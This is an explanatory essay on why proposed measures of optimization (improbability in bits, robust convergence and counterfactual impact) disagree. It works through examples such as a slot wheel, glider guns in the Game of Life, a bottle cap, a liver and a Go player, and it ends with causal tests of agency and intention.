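# Why measures of optimization disagree, and whether optimization is one quantity or several

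## What do the three main measures of optimization measure?

Theorists of agency use "optimization" broadly, for any process that moves some part of the world toward states that rank high on a criterion. A chess player optimizes in this sense, and so do biological evolution and a computer program that searches for the lowest point of a curve. The word is easy to apply in these cases, but optimization is hard to quantify. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel, 2023) compares it to "information" before Claude Shannon, whose theory of communication gave a vague notion a scale, the bit, that works across very different settings. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel looked for a comparable scale for optimization but did not find one that satisfied them.

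Most of the discussion concerns three proposals. The improbability measure scores a result by how unlikely an equally good one would have been without any optimization. A system shows robust convergence if it ends up in the same small set of states from many starting points, even when something disturbs it on the way. Counterfactual impact is the difference a system's presence makes to the outcome. Goal-directedness, the degree to which a goal predicts what a system does, needs separate treatment.

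### Outcomes, rankings and baselines

Suppose a ball comes to rest in one of eight slots on a wheel, numbered 0 to 7. The eight slots are the outcome space, the set of final states that count as possible. A player wants the ball to land in the highest-numbered slot she can get. Her ranking of the slots, from 0 as the worst to 7 as the best, is a preference ordering, which doesn't specify how much better one slot is than another.

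Alex Altair's primer, *Draft: Introduction to optimization* (2023), requires that any two outcomes in such an ordering be comparable, though they may tie. If one outcome ranks below a second and the second below a third, the first must also rank below the third. Altair avoids the word "preference" because outcomes can be ordered without anyone preferring one to another. For example, space probes that land on a cratered planet roll to the bottoms of the craters, and one can rank their positions by depth without assuming that the probes want anything.

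A utility function assigns each outcome a number, and the numbers also show how much better one outcome is than another. They come from choices between gambles. If the player is indifferent between getting slot 5 for certain and a fair coin toss between slots 3 and 7, then the step from 3 to 5 is as large for her as the step from 5 to 7. Multiplying all her utilities by ten, or adding a hundred to each, changes none of these choices, so only ratios of differences in utility are meaningful, as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel stress. For simplicity, let the utility of each slot be its number.

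The last ingredient is the baseline, the probability distribution over outcomes without the optimization in question. If the ball simply rolls, each slot has a one in eight chance. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (2026) combines a baseline and a value function in a model with four states and a setting for optimizing power. At power 0 the states have their baseline probabilities, at power 1 the two better states become more likely, and at power 10 only the best state does. The modeller chooses the power in advance, whereas someone measuring optimization has to calculate a score from what a system did or would do.

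### The improbability measure

The improbability measure goes back to an essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky, *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Take the outcome that the system achieved, add up the baseline probability of every outcome that ranks at least as high, and convert the sum to bits:

bits = −log₂ P(an outcome at least as good as the one achieved)

No other slot on the wheel is as good as slot 7, which has probability 1/8, so reaching it scores 3 bits. Two of the eight slots are at least as good as slot 6, a probability of 1/4, so slot 6 scores 2 bits. Four are at least as good as slot 4, so it scores 1 bit. All eight are at least as good as slot 0, so it scores 0 bits. Each additional bit means that an outcome at least as good is half as likely under the baseline.

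Ties between results change the scores. If you toss three coins and rank the results by the number of heads, three heads score 3 bits, but two heads score only 1 bit, because four of the eight possible sequences have two heads or more.

A ball that rolls with no guidance scores about 1.09 bits on average, rather than zero, because it often lands fairly high by luck. Altair notices something similar and suggests that the useful quantity is the difference in score between two states. Moving the ball from slot 4 to slot 6 then counts as 1 bit of optimization, and leaving it in slot 4 counts as zero.

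The formula uses only the ordering of outcomes, so it ignores how much better one outcome is than another. If the utility of slot 7 rose from 7 to ten trillion, reaching it would still score 3 bits. This is convenient when nobody can say how large such differences are. But as MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel observe, reaching the second best of three outcomes should intuitively count for more when it is almost as good as the best than when it is barely better than the worst. A formula that uses only the ranking gives both cases the same score.

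The score also depends on the choice of outcome space. Suppose a program has to print the smallest non-negative number it can, and it prints zero. If its printer has room for ten digits, the program has hit one outcome in ten billion, which scores about 33 bits. With room for twenty digits, the same trivial act scores about 66 bits. The score rises because there are more possible outcomes worse than zero, even though the task is no harder.

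The score then depends heavily on the baseline, which the analyst has considerable freedom to choose. In Altair's example, a planet's foggy atmosphere hides its craters from whoever sends the probes, so that observer is surprised when the probes cluster. Someone with a map of the craters would expect the clustering and assign a lower score. The phrase "without optimization" also needs some care. A full description of the world's final state includes the system itself, so that state can't occur in a world without the system. To compare the two worlds, one has to describe outcomes coarsely enough to leave the system out, for example by recording that the ball is in slot 7 but not whether a hand put it there.

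Yudkowsky interprets the bits as a measure of how surprised an observer would be by so good a result if she believed that no optimizer was at work. On this reading, a high score is strong evidence for an optimizer. One reader's reply to the essay compares this inference to a familiar fallacy about p-values, and the objection seems right. If any optimizer nearby would have achieved at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit result is evidence against an optimizer, even though its baseline chance is only 1 in 1,024. The score measures how rare a result is under the baseline, but inferring a cause also requires the distribution of results that an optimizer would have produced.

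### Robust convergence

Robust convergence describes how a system changes over time, so a single final state cannot show it. A system has this property if it tends toward a small set of states, the target set, from anywhere in a larger set, the basin of attraction, and continues to do so when disturbed. The definition entered this discussion in 2020, but the idea is older. In the mathematics of dynamical systems, which are systems whose state changes over time by fixed rules, the target set is called an attractor. "System" here covers both whatever does the optimizing and whatever it works on. A growing tree qualifies, although no single part of it is the optimizer.

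For example, a program can compute the square root of two by minimizing the function (x² − 2)², which has its lowest value, zero, where x² equals 2. The program starts with an estimate, say 1.0, and repeatedly moves it downhill by one hundredth of the function's slope at that point. The slope at 1.0 is −4, so the next estimate is 1.04. The one after that is about 1.08, and later estimates approach 1.41421. If someone uses a debugger to change the estimate to 3 while the program is running, the next estimates are 2.16 and about 1.93, and the program eventually settles on the same answer. Most software would crash or print something wrong if its data were overwritten like this.

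With this step size, the program returns to the square root of two from any positive estimate up to about 5.2. Overwriting the estimate with 8 makes the following estimates swing further and further from zero. Overwriting it with −1 makes the program settle on minus the square root of two, which is the function's other lowest point. That counts as recovery only if the analyst included both roots in the target set. Measuring robust convergence doesn't require a baseline, but the analyst must decide which final states to group together as the target and which disturbances to try. The choice of disturbances matters because a program that recovers from a change to its estimate could easily fail to recover from a change to its code.

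By this standard, a billiard table with the balls in motion does not optimize. Nudging one ball changes where they all come to rest, and the table does not return to any particular set of resting positions.

Such an analysis gives a description more than a score. One can list the disturbances a system withstands and how large they may be, but adding them up is harder. In a second draft, *The optimization toolbox* (2023), Altair treats robustness as a separate quantity from the bits of a state and is unsure that any single intuitive measure of it exists. Flipping one bit in a computer's memory can wreck an optimizing process, while shifting a particle on the far side of the world barely affects it, and the two disturbances have no obvious common unit.

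### Counterfactual impact

Counterfactual impact is a subtraction:

impact = value of the outcome with the system − value of the outcome without it

*Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* (Filan, 2018) argues against the view that a system optimizes an objective to the extent that the objective comes out much higher than it would if the system did not exist or did something random.

If the player leaves the wheel alone, the average utility is 3.5. The table shows her impact, measured from that average, next to the bits for the same result.

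| Final slot | Improbability (bits) | Impact (utility) |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 3 | +3.5 |
| 6 | 2 | +2.5 |
| 4 | 1 | +0.5 |
| 3 | 0.68 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 0 | −3.5 |

Both columns fall together here, but impact can be negative, whereas the bits stop at zero. The unit of impact is also arbitrary. Multiplying all utilities by ten turns 3.5 into 35, so an impact is meaningful only in comparison with others on the same scale. Impact also depends heavily on the size of the prize, which made no difference to the bits. If slot 7 is worth ten trillion, the unguided ball is worth 1.25 trillion on average, so a player who carefully places it in slot 6 has a large negative impact, even though she still scores 2 bits.

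"Without" the system can mean that the system is removed or that something else takes its place. *Some Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* (2024) allows for comparing other agents with a reference agent that does nothing. *Counterfactual harm* (2022) compares a user's utility with what it would have been had the agent taken a default action. It also separates the difference into benefit and harm, which an average combines. For example, a treatment that makes every patient better off by 1 has the same average impact as one that makes half of them better off by 3 and the other half worse off by 1, but only the second harms anyone.

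Research on systems of many agents offers another reading. In *Collective Intelligence, Data Routing and Braess' Paradox* (2011), an agent's "wonderful life utility" is the utility of the actual world minus that of a virtual world in which the agent's part, and whatever it affected, is set to zero and everything else stays the same. This calculation doesn't estimate what would have happened without the agent, which can be very different. For example, if a nurse were absent from a ward, the hospital would call in a replacement, but setting her work to zero in the record of the day leaves her patients without care.

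Filan reasonably counts Yudkowsky's definition as a measure of this counterfactual type, since an analyst can use the world without the system as the baseline. The two quantities still differ. Suppose a robot tidies a room that would have had a 1 in 2,048 chance of being tidy without it. By Yudkowsky's definition, that is 11 bits of optimization. If a tidy room is worth 1 and an untidy one 0, the robot's impact is 0.9995. If the chance had been about 1 in 4 million, the bits would double to 22, but the impact would rise by less than 0.001.

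### Why the measures can disagree

The improbability measure depends on one final outcome, an ordering and a baseline. Robust convergence depends on a whole system, a target set and a range of disturbances. Counterfactual impact depends on an outcome, a utility function and an alternative world. Because the three measure different things, the value of one does not determine the values of the others.

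If we know only that the player's ball is in slot 7 and that the baseline gave every slot the same chance, we can calculate that the result is worth 3 bits. We can't tell whether the wheel slopes toward slot 7 from every side, so that a displaced ball would roll back, or whether the ball got there by one lucky bounce. We also can't tell how much impact the player had. A friend may have been ready to put the ball in slot 7 if the player failed, in which case the player's presence made no difference. The baseline leaves out both the player and the friend, while the alternative world used to measure impact leaves out only the player. Filan's *Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* relies on a case of this kind, and he expects a definition based on convergence to give a different result.

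Knowing everything about the wheel's motion does not determine the number of bits either. If the wheel slopes so strongly toward slot 7 that the ball always ends there, an observer whose baseline includes the slope will score the result at 0 bits, while one who assumed a level wheel will score it at 3 bits.

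## Does hitting an improbable outcome go together with reaching it reliably?

Suppose a task has 1,024 possible outcomes, ranked from 1 (best) to 1,024 (worst) and all equally likely under the baseline. The table below compares three hypothetical systems on this task. Each can begin in any of 1,024 starting states. The robustness column counts the starting states from which a system reaches the rank shown; from all others, it ends at rank 1,024. The example assigns no utilities to outcomes, so impact here means the bits of the actual result minus the bits of the result without the system.

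| System | Rank reached | Improbability (bits) | Robustness (starting states) | Rank without the system | Impact (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 10 | 50 | 2 (9 bits) | +1 |
| B | 256 | 2 | 800 | 1,024 (0 bits) | +2 |
| C | 16 | 6 | 1,000 | 1 (10 bits) | −4 |

Improbability ranks the systems A, C, B. Robustness ranks them C, B, A. Impact ranks them B, A, C, with C last because it prevents a better result that would have happened without it. No two systems keep the same order on all three measures. A majority vote among the measures doesn't give a consistent ranking either, since it puts B above A, A above C and C above B.

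The figures in the robustness column are not directly comparable, because each system is measured against its own target and A's is by far the hardest. If all three had to reach one of the top 16 outcomes, C would succeed from 1,000 starting states, A from 50 and B from none. If only rank 1 counted, A would still succeed from 50 and the others from none. A can therefore be the least or the most robust of the three, depending on the target.

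Within one system, the two quantities constrain each other. A narrower target is worth more bits, but it can't have more starting states leading to it than a wider target that contains it. A target of all 1,024 outcomes is worth 0 bits, and every system reaches it from every starting state. This constraint doesn't hold between different systems, as A and C show.

A system that regularly gets improbable results has to both hit improbable outcomes and reach them reliably. From a random starting state, A reaches rank 1 about 5% of the time, which is 50 times the baseline rate but still unreliable. *Robust Constraint*, an unfinished note on the concept of optimization, goes further and holds that all optimization is robust. Someone who carves a rock doesn't want it to crumble a moment later, and even if she doesn't mind, her plan has to survive whatever happens while she works. This seems right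 for any task with many steps, but it leaves open how much the plan has to survive, since even a plan that works only in mild weather is robust to something.

### The ball, the robot and the rocket

The definition of robust convergence comes from Alex Flint. Victoria Krakovna and Ramana Kumar build on it in *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* (2021) and reuse several of his examples. In one, a ball rolls to the bottom of a valley from wherever it starts. In another, the valley also contains a robot whose goal is to get the ball to the bottom.

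The ball ends in the same place whether it rolls down by itself or a robot moves it, so the same baseline gives both results the same number of bits. If the baseline makes the ball equally likely to end up on any of 1,024 patches of ground, and the bottom is one of them, both results get 10 bits. But the robot's success is more robust. If somebody builds a barrier halfway down the slope, the ball on its own stops behind it, while a capable robot lifts it over. If somebody reshapes the ball into a cube, it will probably stay where it is until the robot pushes it.

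The robot also adds new ways to fail. Cutting one of its wires may do little harm, since gravity still acts on the ball, but a single flipped bit in its memory could reverse a sign in its code and make it carry the ball to the highest point. Without the robot, a change that small would almost never keep the ball from reaching the bottom. Flint counts the valley with the robot as the stronger optimizing system because it withstands a wider range of disturbances. This ranking is reasonable where barriers are common and memory faults are rare, but it depends on a judgement about which disturbances matter.

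Krakovna and Kumar suspect a more general conflict between how easily a system can be given a new goal and how robustly it pursues its current one. If a small change can give the system a new goal, then surroundings that happen to make that change will divert it from the old one. Their example is a computer built inside the Game of Life, a simulated grid of cells. Changing the computer's input makes it compute something else, so it can't be robust to surroundings that alter its input. Control theory has its own theorems about what a system must give up to be robust.

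Altair's introductory *Draft* compares two examples that differ in both how improbable the outcome is and how reliably it is reached. In one, space probes roll into craters on a planet. In the other, a rocket carries samples from that planet back to Earth. The probes reach the bottom almost regardless of what is inside them. The rocket needs a very specific construction even to leave the ground, but Altair considers its result much more impressive. He doesn't calculate a score, which would again depend on the baseline. If the baseline spreads the samples evenly over a region of space containing both planets, their arrival on Earth is extraordinarily improbable. If it assumes that they leave the launch site on some orbit with the rocket's energy, their arrival is much less surprising.

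Moving billiard balls don't recover from a nudge, but they can still get a high optimization score. If each of 15 balls can stop in any of 1,000 places, an analyst who ranks the actual final arrangement above all others can assign the table about 150 bits of optimization. Analysts can always choose such a ranking after the event, and *Defining optimization*, a page from a research wiki, lists this among the difficulties a good definition has to address.

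A satellite is less sensitive than the billiard balls, but it doesn't converge either. A small push moves it to a slightly different orbit, where it stays. If the target is a wide band around the old orbit, the satellite stays inside the band after the push. But a satellite that starts outside the band doesn't move into it, so the band has no basin of attraction larger than itself.

Flint says that he looks mainly at robustness, while Yudkowsky looks at the improbability of the final state. But robustness also appears in Yudkowsky's essay. According to *Measuring Optimization Power*, talk of optimization is useful when people who disturb a system can no longer predict its intermediate steps but can still predict a narrow final outcome. Yudkowsky treats this as a condition for using the concept, and his measure in bits does not include it.

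*Robust Constraint* rejects any definition that counts the ball in the valley as optimizing, unless there is good theoretical reason or evidence that the definition is useful. *Defining optimization* accepts the ball but concedes that simple attractors like this one are boring, since people care about optimization because it is surprising or impressive. Both reactions suggest that robustness alone isn't enough.

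### Flipping cells in the Game of Life

Robustness is easier to measure in a world where every disturbance is of the same kind. John Conway's Game of Life is an infinite grid of cells, each live or dead. In each generation, a dead cell with exactly three live neighbours comes to life, and a live cell survives only if it has two or three. Some patterns do not change. A glider moves diagonally across the grid, and a glider gun is a larger pattern that produces one glider after another.

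In his second *Draft*, Altair proposes to test such a gun on an otherwise empty board. He would rank boards by the number of gliders on them, flip one cell, run the board for 1,000 generations and record how many fewer gliders it had than it would have had without the flip. He would repeat this for every cell and plot how many flips caused each size of loss. He expects two clumps, because most flips would either cause no loss or destroy the gun and leave only a few gliders by chance. A spread of intermediate losses would mean that the gun fails gracefully. Altair had not run the test when he posted the draft.

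The same procedure could help locate an optimizer. If flipping a few particular cells ruins the result, Altair thinks it reasonable to say the optimizer is in those cells. In other systems, the procedure would find no such place. For example, if someone destroyed all the life in any one square mile of the Earth's surface, living things would eventually fill it again.

In *Conway's game "Life" perturbed*, Vidunas and Vaicekauskas (2025) flipped single cells in and around nine smaller, common patterns and followed each result until it settled. One of the nine is the block, a square of four live cells. If one of these cells dies, it has exactly three live neighbours, so it returns in the next generation. But 28 of the flips that bring a nearby dead cell to life destroy the block. Four of them produce a pattern called a boat, eight produce a beehive, and the other 16 leave either an empty grid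 or a pattern outside the nine.

The number of flips that turn a pattern into something else ranges from 25 for the tub and the blinker to 52 for the pond. This partly reflects size, since the pond has eight live cells and the blinker three. The glider's number is 32, averaged over the phases of its movement. *The Cognitive Domain of a Glider in the Game of Life* divides disturbances into those that destroy a glider and those that don't. A surviving glider may be on a new course, in which case it has recovered if the target is any glider but not if the target is its old path. Krakovna and Kumar compare gliders to satellites for this reason.

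In *Resilient Life*, Cika, Cohen and colleagues (2020) disturbed many patterns by adding or killing one or two cells. They found that recovery is rare, though some structural features make it more likely. They used three metrics of recovery. The first requires the resulting pattern to be identical to the original, the second allows a larger pattern that includes the original, and the third measures how much the two overlap. A pattern that rebuilds itself but leaves debris nearby fails on the first metric and may pass on the second. A common unit for disturbances therefore does not guarantee a common measure of recovery.

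This supports Altair's doubt that robustness has any single measure. For systems with continuous variables, he considers how fast the score changes as each variable changes. He prefers the approach his second *Draft* suggests, which is to take a probability distribution over possible states and look at the average and spread of the results. His reason is that people care about robustness because they don't know exactly what state a system is in or what will happen to it.

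The empty board in the Game of Life scores highly on both measures, though reaching it is hardly an achievement. Vidunas and Vaicekauskas also studied small boards whose opposite edges join up. On boards of up to 10 by 10 cells, the empty board was the only pattern they found that flipping a single cell could never destroy. It survives because a lone live cell dies at once. If the baseline makes each cell live or dead with equal chance, an empty 10 by 10 board has a probability of one in 2¹⁰⁰, so it scores 100 bits for someone who prefers boards with fewer live cells.

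Krakovna and Kumar at first counted the empty board as an optimizing system. They withdrew the example when they noticed that, by the same reasoning, every finite pattern would count. Any finite pattern has empty space around it where one can add a few cells that will die out on their own, so the pattern "recovers" from this change however fragile it is in other ways.

### Adding states that make no difference

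Both measures can rise when an analyst adds possibilities that have nothing to do with the task, such as cells that die out on their own. The program that prints zero gains 33 bits when its printer has room for twenty digits instead of ten. A reader's comment on *Measuring Optimization Power* gives the example of compressing the human genome. Raising the limit on program size from one gigabyte to ten probably doesn't change the difficulty, but if the baseline makes all permitted programs equally likely, it adds about 72 billion bits to the score of the same solution.

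Robust convergence has a similar weakness. Krakovna and Kumar suggest that a system seems more like an optimizer when it works in a larger range of surroundings and has a smaller target, but they leave open how to measure either size. The simplest way is to divide the number of states in the basin by the number in the target set. That ratio is 2⁶⁴ for a program that only writes zero into a 64-bit variable, and 2¹²⁸ if the variable has 128 bits. Any system can get a higher ratio by also resetting irrelevant variables. If the program that computes the square root of two also set ten on/off switches to zero at every step, its basin would contain 1,024 times as many states and its target set would stay the same size, but it would be no better at finding square roots.

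Using the share of starting states that succeed, instead of the ratio, avoids this problem because the switches multiply successful and unsuccessful starts alike. But the share changes when some starting states are described in more detail than others. Suppose an analyst divides each of A's 50 successful starting states into 100 finer ones and leaves the other 974 alone. A's share rises from about 5% to about 84%, although A behaves as before.

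The share of harmless disturbances is just as easy to inflate. The best-known glider gun fits into a rectangle of 36 by 9 cells, and a single flip can't affect it from more than two cells away, so at most 520 cells can matter. If Altair flipped every cell in a 100 by 100 square around the gun, at least 94.8% of the flips would be harmless. In a 1,000 by 1,000 square, at least 99.9% would be. A reader of *Optimization Concepts in the Game of Life* gives the example of two planets 20 light years away that are falling toward each other and will collide whatever people do on Earth. Counting everything people might do as a disturbance makes the collision look extremely robust.

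To fix this, Altair's second *Draft* suggests leaving out irrelevant details, either by restricting the model to a local region or by using a ranking that ignores distant details. Such a ranking can keep the number of bits from rising, because states that differ only in those details become ties. But it still lets an analyst count distant disturbances as ones that the system survived. Preventing that requires removing the distant region from the model, which can also remove real dangers. For example, a particle that starts far away may later arrive as a cosmic ray and flip a bit in the robot's memory.

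Another option is to count harmful disturbances instead of harmless ones, as Vidunas and Vaicekauskas do. The block has 28 harmful flips no matter how much empty grid surrounds it. This count works well for comparing the same pattern across different boards, but large patterns tend to score worse because they have more places where a disturbance can do harm.

A more general fix is to stop deriving probabilities from the number of states. According to a footnote in Altair's introductory *Draft*, stretching or compressing the scale used to rank states doesn't change the number of bits as long as each state keeps its probability. The printer causes trouble only because a uniform baseline redistributes probability whenever the list of outcomes grows. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* allows the baseline to come from beliefs about what happens if one takes no action or a default action. *Some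 Problems with Ordinal Optimization Frame* describes how to compute a baseline by putting a reference agent in the environment, starting from a known distribution over initial states, and calculating the probability of each later state at each time step.

If the reference program prints a single random digit, printing zero scores about 3.3 bits, whether the printer has room for ten digits or twenty. The score is 0 bits if the reference program always prints zero, and infinite if it never does. Whoever uses the measure still has to choose the reference program and, for systems that keep running, when to make the comparison.

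Another reader of *Measuring Optimization Power* would use a universal prior, which gives an output more probability if short programs can produce it. Zero would then be a likely output on any printer. The prior depends on the programming language, but switching to another general-purpose language changes the scores by at most a fixed number of bits. That change hardly matters for very large scores, but it could easily reverse the order of systems like A, B and C, whose scores are only a few bits apart. The universal prior also can't be computed exactly, and it doesn't describe what would have happened without the system.

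Probabilities also help with robustness, as Altair suggests. If robustness is the chance that a system reaches its target, given a distribution over starting states and disturbances, then splitting A's starting states has no effect, because the pieces divide the original probability between them. Irrelevant switches and distant planets no longer affect the measure either. But robustness now depends on what the analyst expects to happen. The ball with the robot will rate as more robust than the ball alone if the analyst expects barriers in the valley, but less robust if they expect memory faults and no barriers.

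## Can a system make a large difference without aiming at it?

If a bottle's lid were missing or had a hole in it, the water would eventually evaporate or spill, so the lid has a large impact on how much water stays inside. Filan's *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers* uses this case to argue against defining optimization by impact. The lid's designer wanted the water to stay in, but the lid itself is just a rigid object.

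Filan doesn't think this example is decisive. Someone could reply that an optimizer has to be easier to describe by its goal than by its mechanism, and a lid is easy to describe by its shape. His other example, his liver, is harder to dismiss this way. If it stopped working, he would die and his bank balance would end up much lower. Given how the rest of his body works, it is also hard to think of anything else the liver could do that would make him much richer. Judged by results, it is close to the best possible optimizer of his bank balance, even though its functions are to clear toxins, make proteins and produce chemicals for digestion.

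The liver has just as large an impact on everything else that requires Filan to be alive, including the tax he pays and the number of emails he sends. A large impact shows only that a quantity depends on the system. To aim at a result, the system must also behave as it does because of that result.

One reader of the essay pointed out that optimizers produced both the lid and the liver, and suggested that a system's large impact shows that it is downstream of an optimizer. Filan answered that, by that reasoning, the Earth's crust would be downstream of something that optimizes the number of Holiday Inns, since there would be no hotels without the crust.

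### A Go player with a master behind him

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt questioned the principle that people are responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. In a typical Frankfurt case, a woman decides to shoot a man and does. Without her knowledge, a neuroscientist has put a chip in her brain that would have made her shoot if she had decided not to. She seems responsible, although the man would have died either way.

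*Frankfurt-style counterexamples for definitions of optimization* applies the same idea to a game of Go. Filan imagines the consequences of each possible move and plays those that make him more likely to win. He doesn't know that the Go master Shin Jinseo is standing behind him, ready to take over if Filan vanishes or starts playing very badly. Removing Filan would therefore improve his side's chances, but it would be absurd to conclude that he is optimizing to lose.

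The size and sign of Filan's impact depend on the alternative world. Suppose Filan beats this opponent 60% of the time, while an average club player would win 50% and Shin 95%. Shin leaves club-level players alone.

| Alternative world | Side's chance of winning | Filan's impact (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Filan vanishes and Shin takes over | 95% | −35 |
| Filan's moves become random and Shin takes over | 95% | −35 |
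| An average club player sits in Filan's seat | 50% | +10 |
| Filan and Shin both vanish, so the side forfeits | 0% | +60 |

The sign changes although Filan plays the same moves throughout. Comparing him with an average player would measure how well he plays relative to others, not whether he aims to win. This kind of baseline still seems like an improvement, and it works for the lid and the liver, which have an impact near zero because another lid or another healthy liver would have done about as well. But an unusually tight lid would have a positive impact, and a player who wins 45% of the time would have a negative one, however hard he tries to win.

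The choice between removal and replacement matters a great deal when a system owes its impact to its position. Suppose an idiot king and a brilliant peasant both want more roads. The king gets 100 kilometres built, where a typical king would have managed 300. The peasant builds 3 kilometres, where a typical peasant would have built 1. If no roads would be built without them, their impacts are 100 and 3. Compared with a typical king and a typical peasant, their impacts are −200 and +2. The first measure is more useful to someone worried about what the king might do, since he commands the kingdom's resources however foolish he is, while the second is more useful for choosing an adviser.

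### The average over starting states

Altair's second draft, *The optimization toolbox*, proposes a baseline that doesn't require removing or replacing anything. He calls the resulting measure "counterfactual optimization". The analyst takes the number of bits a system gains from start to finish and subtracts the average gain over a set of possible starting states:

counterfactual optimization = gain from this start − average gain over all starts

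Altair's reason is that some systems move up the ordering by default, and he wants to know whether a particular trajectory did better than that. Suppose the eight-slot wheel slopes so that the ball always rolls to slot 7, while the baseline still assumes a level wheel. The average gain is then 1.91 bits, which is the 3 bits for slot 7 minus the starting slots' average of 1.09. A ball that starts in slot 6 gains 1 bit, so its counterfactual optimization is −0.91. If the roll is instead compared with the ball staying where it is, it counts as +1. A ball that starts in slot 0 rolls down the same slope to the same slot, but it gets +1.09 by Altair's measure.

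Altair thinks measures like this let us discuss bottle caps as optimizers much more precisely. But for a cap, the score depends on which bottles are in the set. If every bottle has a tight cap, they all keep their water and each scores zero. If half have no cap, the capped bottles score above zero. A reader of the draft was surprised to see bottle caps discussed here. He thought the real reason a cap isn't an optimizer is that it stops working when its surroundings change, which is a point about robustness.

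Flint's definition of robust convergence supports this reader. In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Flint claims that it resolves Filan's difficult cases. It seems to settle the bottle cap, because spilled water doesn't return to a capped bottle. Filan thinks the definition would also count the Go player as optimizing to win, though perhaps only against a weaker opponent. The liver is harder because the definition applies to the whole person, who may recover from many setbacks in earning a living. In *Discovering Agents* (2022), Kenton, Kumar and colleagues object that the definition leaves open which part of an optimizing system is the agent and which is the environment.

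Altair's procedure for locating an optimizer by damaging parts of a system would count a person's liver, as well as their brain, as part of the optimizer that earns them money. He makes an exception for outside accidents. If changing some empty cells in the Game of Life creates an object that flies into the optimizer and destroys it, like an asteroid, he wouldn't count those cells as part of the optimizer, and would call the absence of asteroids a prerequisite for its success. A working liver seems to be a prerequisite for earning money in much the same sense, but the procedure has no general rule for telling prerequisites from parts.

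### Goals and mistaken beliefs

One reply to Filan's Go example is that it may not be a counterexample. If the player's goal is for his side to win, staying in the seat is a failure, because letting Shin play would serve that goal better. The player may still be optimizing strongly for something else, such as winning by himself or having fun. The choice of goal, like the choice of baseline, can change the sign of the impact. If the goal is for Filan to win by himself, his impact is +60 points even with Shin in the room, because he can't win by himself if he vanishes.

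This defence works for anything, because whatever people do, one can say that they are optimizing for doing exactly that. The reply therefore requires the goal to be simple to state in some language chosen beforehand. It also concedes that simplicity doesn't solve the problem that the player may be mistaken about his situation. Filan doesn't know that Shin is there, so he may want his side to win and be unaware of a better way to achieve it.

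To illustrate the problem, the reply describes Alice, who has spent her whole life in a room with one button. People outside have told her that pressing it creates nice paintings and given her every kind of proof, but it actually destroys them. Alice loves paintings, so she presses the button regularly. Anyone who infers her goal from what she achieves will conclude that she wants to destroy paintings.

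Alice's case is a stronger objection to judging aim by results than the Go player's. His negative impact disappears if the baseline leaves out Shin, but no similar change gives Alice a positive impact. Without her, more paintings would survive, so her impact is negative. A typical person in her place would believe the same lies and press the button as often, so the same number of paintings would be lost and her impact would be zero. Her impact is positive only when averaged over all the worlds in which someone could have her evidence. If the button creates a painting in 999 out of 1,000 of those worlds and destroys one in the last, a press adds 0.998 paintings on average.

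Someone has to assign probabilities to those worlds. If the same probabilities are used for every agent, any agent with different beliefs looks foolish. The alternative is to use each agent's own probabilities, but that requires finding out what the agent believes and what concepts it uses to represent the world, which is the core problem according to the reply.

### Causal tests of aim

If Filan cared only about his side winning and someone told him about Shin, he would give up his seat. If Alice learned the truth, she would stop pressing the button. These responses are better evidence of aim than the results are, and several proposals try to build a formal test from how a system responds to change.

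Bostock (2023), in *Mathematically Defined Optimization Captures a Lot of Useful Information*, stays closest to measuring impact. The system, called A, remains in place in the alternative world, but it can no longer respond to anything. The measure compares how strongly an earlier quantity p affects a later quantity f in the two cases:

Op(A; p, f) = −log(df/dp when A responds ÷ df/dp when A is frozen)

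Suppose a room is one degree warmer than usual in the morning. If the thermostat were frozen, the room would still be one degree warmer at noon, but if the thermostat responds, the room is only an eighth of a degree warmer. The thermostat shrinks the difference by a factor of 8, so it scores 3 using logarithms to base 2. A bottle's lid stays the same whether or not somebody tips the bottle, so freezing it changes nothing and it scores 0. This measure therefore matches intuition about the lid, while a measure based on removing the lid does not.

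But the measure fails on the liver. Suppose an extra gram of some toxin costs Filan $1 in later income when his liver responds to it, and would cost him $8 if the liver worked at a fixed rate. The liver then scores 3 for stabilizing his bank balance. The measure also fails on the Go player. Suppose a slightly stronger opponent lowers the side's chance of winning by 4 percentage points when Filan responds, but by only 1 point when his moves are frozen, because they soon become terrible and Shin takes over. Filan then scores −2. Position also affects the measure, since a thermostat with a more powerful heater scores higher.

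Kenton and colleagues use a different test, defining an agent as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if those actions affected the world differently. A rock of exactly the right size to block a pipe is very good at stopping the flow, but it wouldn't adapt if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent. Their main example is a mouse that can go left or right on ice, which makes it slip the opposite way a quarter of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time, so going right gets the mouse the cheese 70% of the time, and going left 30%. If an experimenter changes the 90% to 10%, these figures swap, and a mouse that has learned about the change will go left.

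All three of Filan's cases come out as they should:

- If the lid's material began to poison the water so that people poured it away, the lid would stay where it was. It isn't aiming to keep water in the bottle.
- If Filan's bank began to pay him for every gram of toxin left in his blood, his liver would go on clearing toxins. It isn't aiming at his bank balance.
- If the rules changed so that the player with less territory won, and somebody told Filan, he would play different moves. He is aiming to win.

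The last result holds even when Shin is present. The procedure varies one part of the situation while holding the others fixed, and repeats this for every way of fixing them. One of those ways keeps Shin out of the game, and in that case Filan's moves clearly respond to the rules. However, Kenton and colleagues found that the method treats separate agents as one if they share a utility, so it would count Filan and Shin as a single agent if both care only about their side winning.

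The answer also depends on where the analyst draws the boundary of the system. A thermostat doesn't adapt if somebody rewires the heater to cool the room, but designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues therefore count the thermostat together with its creation process as an agent. By the same reasoning, a lid together with its manufacturer aims to keep water in bottles. The liver together with evolution may aim at survival and reproduction, but hardly at money, since a change in banking rules would not have produced a different liver. If optimizers made the lid and the liver, it seems better to ask what changes would have led them to make something different than to infer an optimizer from a large impact.

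Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, test for intention by changing the outcome instead of the effects of the action. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome too. For example, a man burns down his garage to collect the insurance, and the fire destroys a neighbour's car. He would no longer want the fire if he were certain to get the money anyway. He would still want the fire if only the destruction of the car were certain, so he intended to get the money but not to destroy the car.

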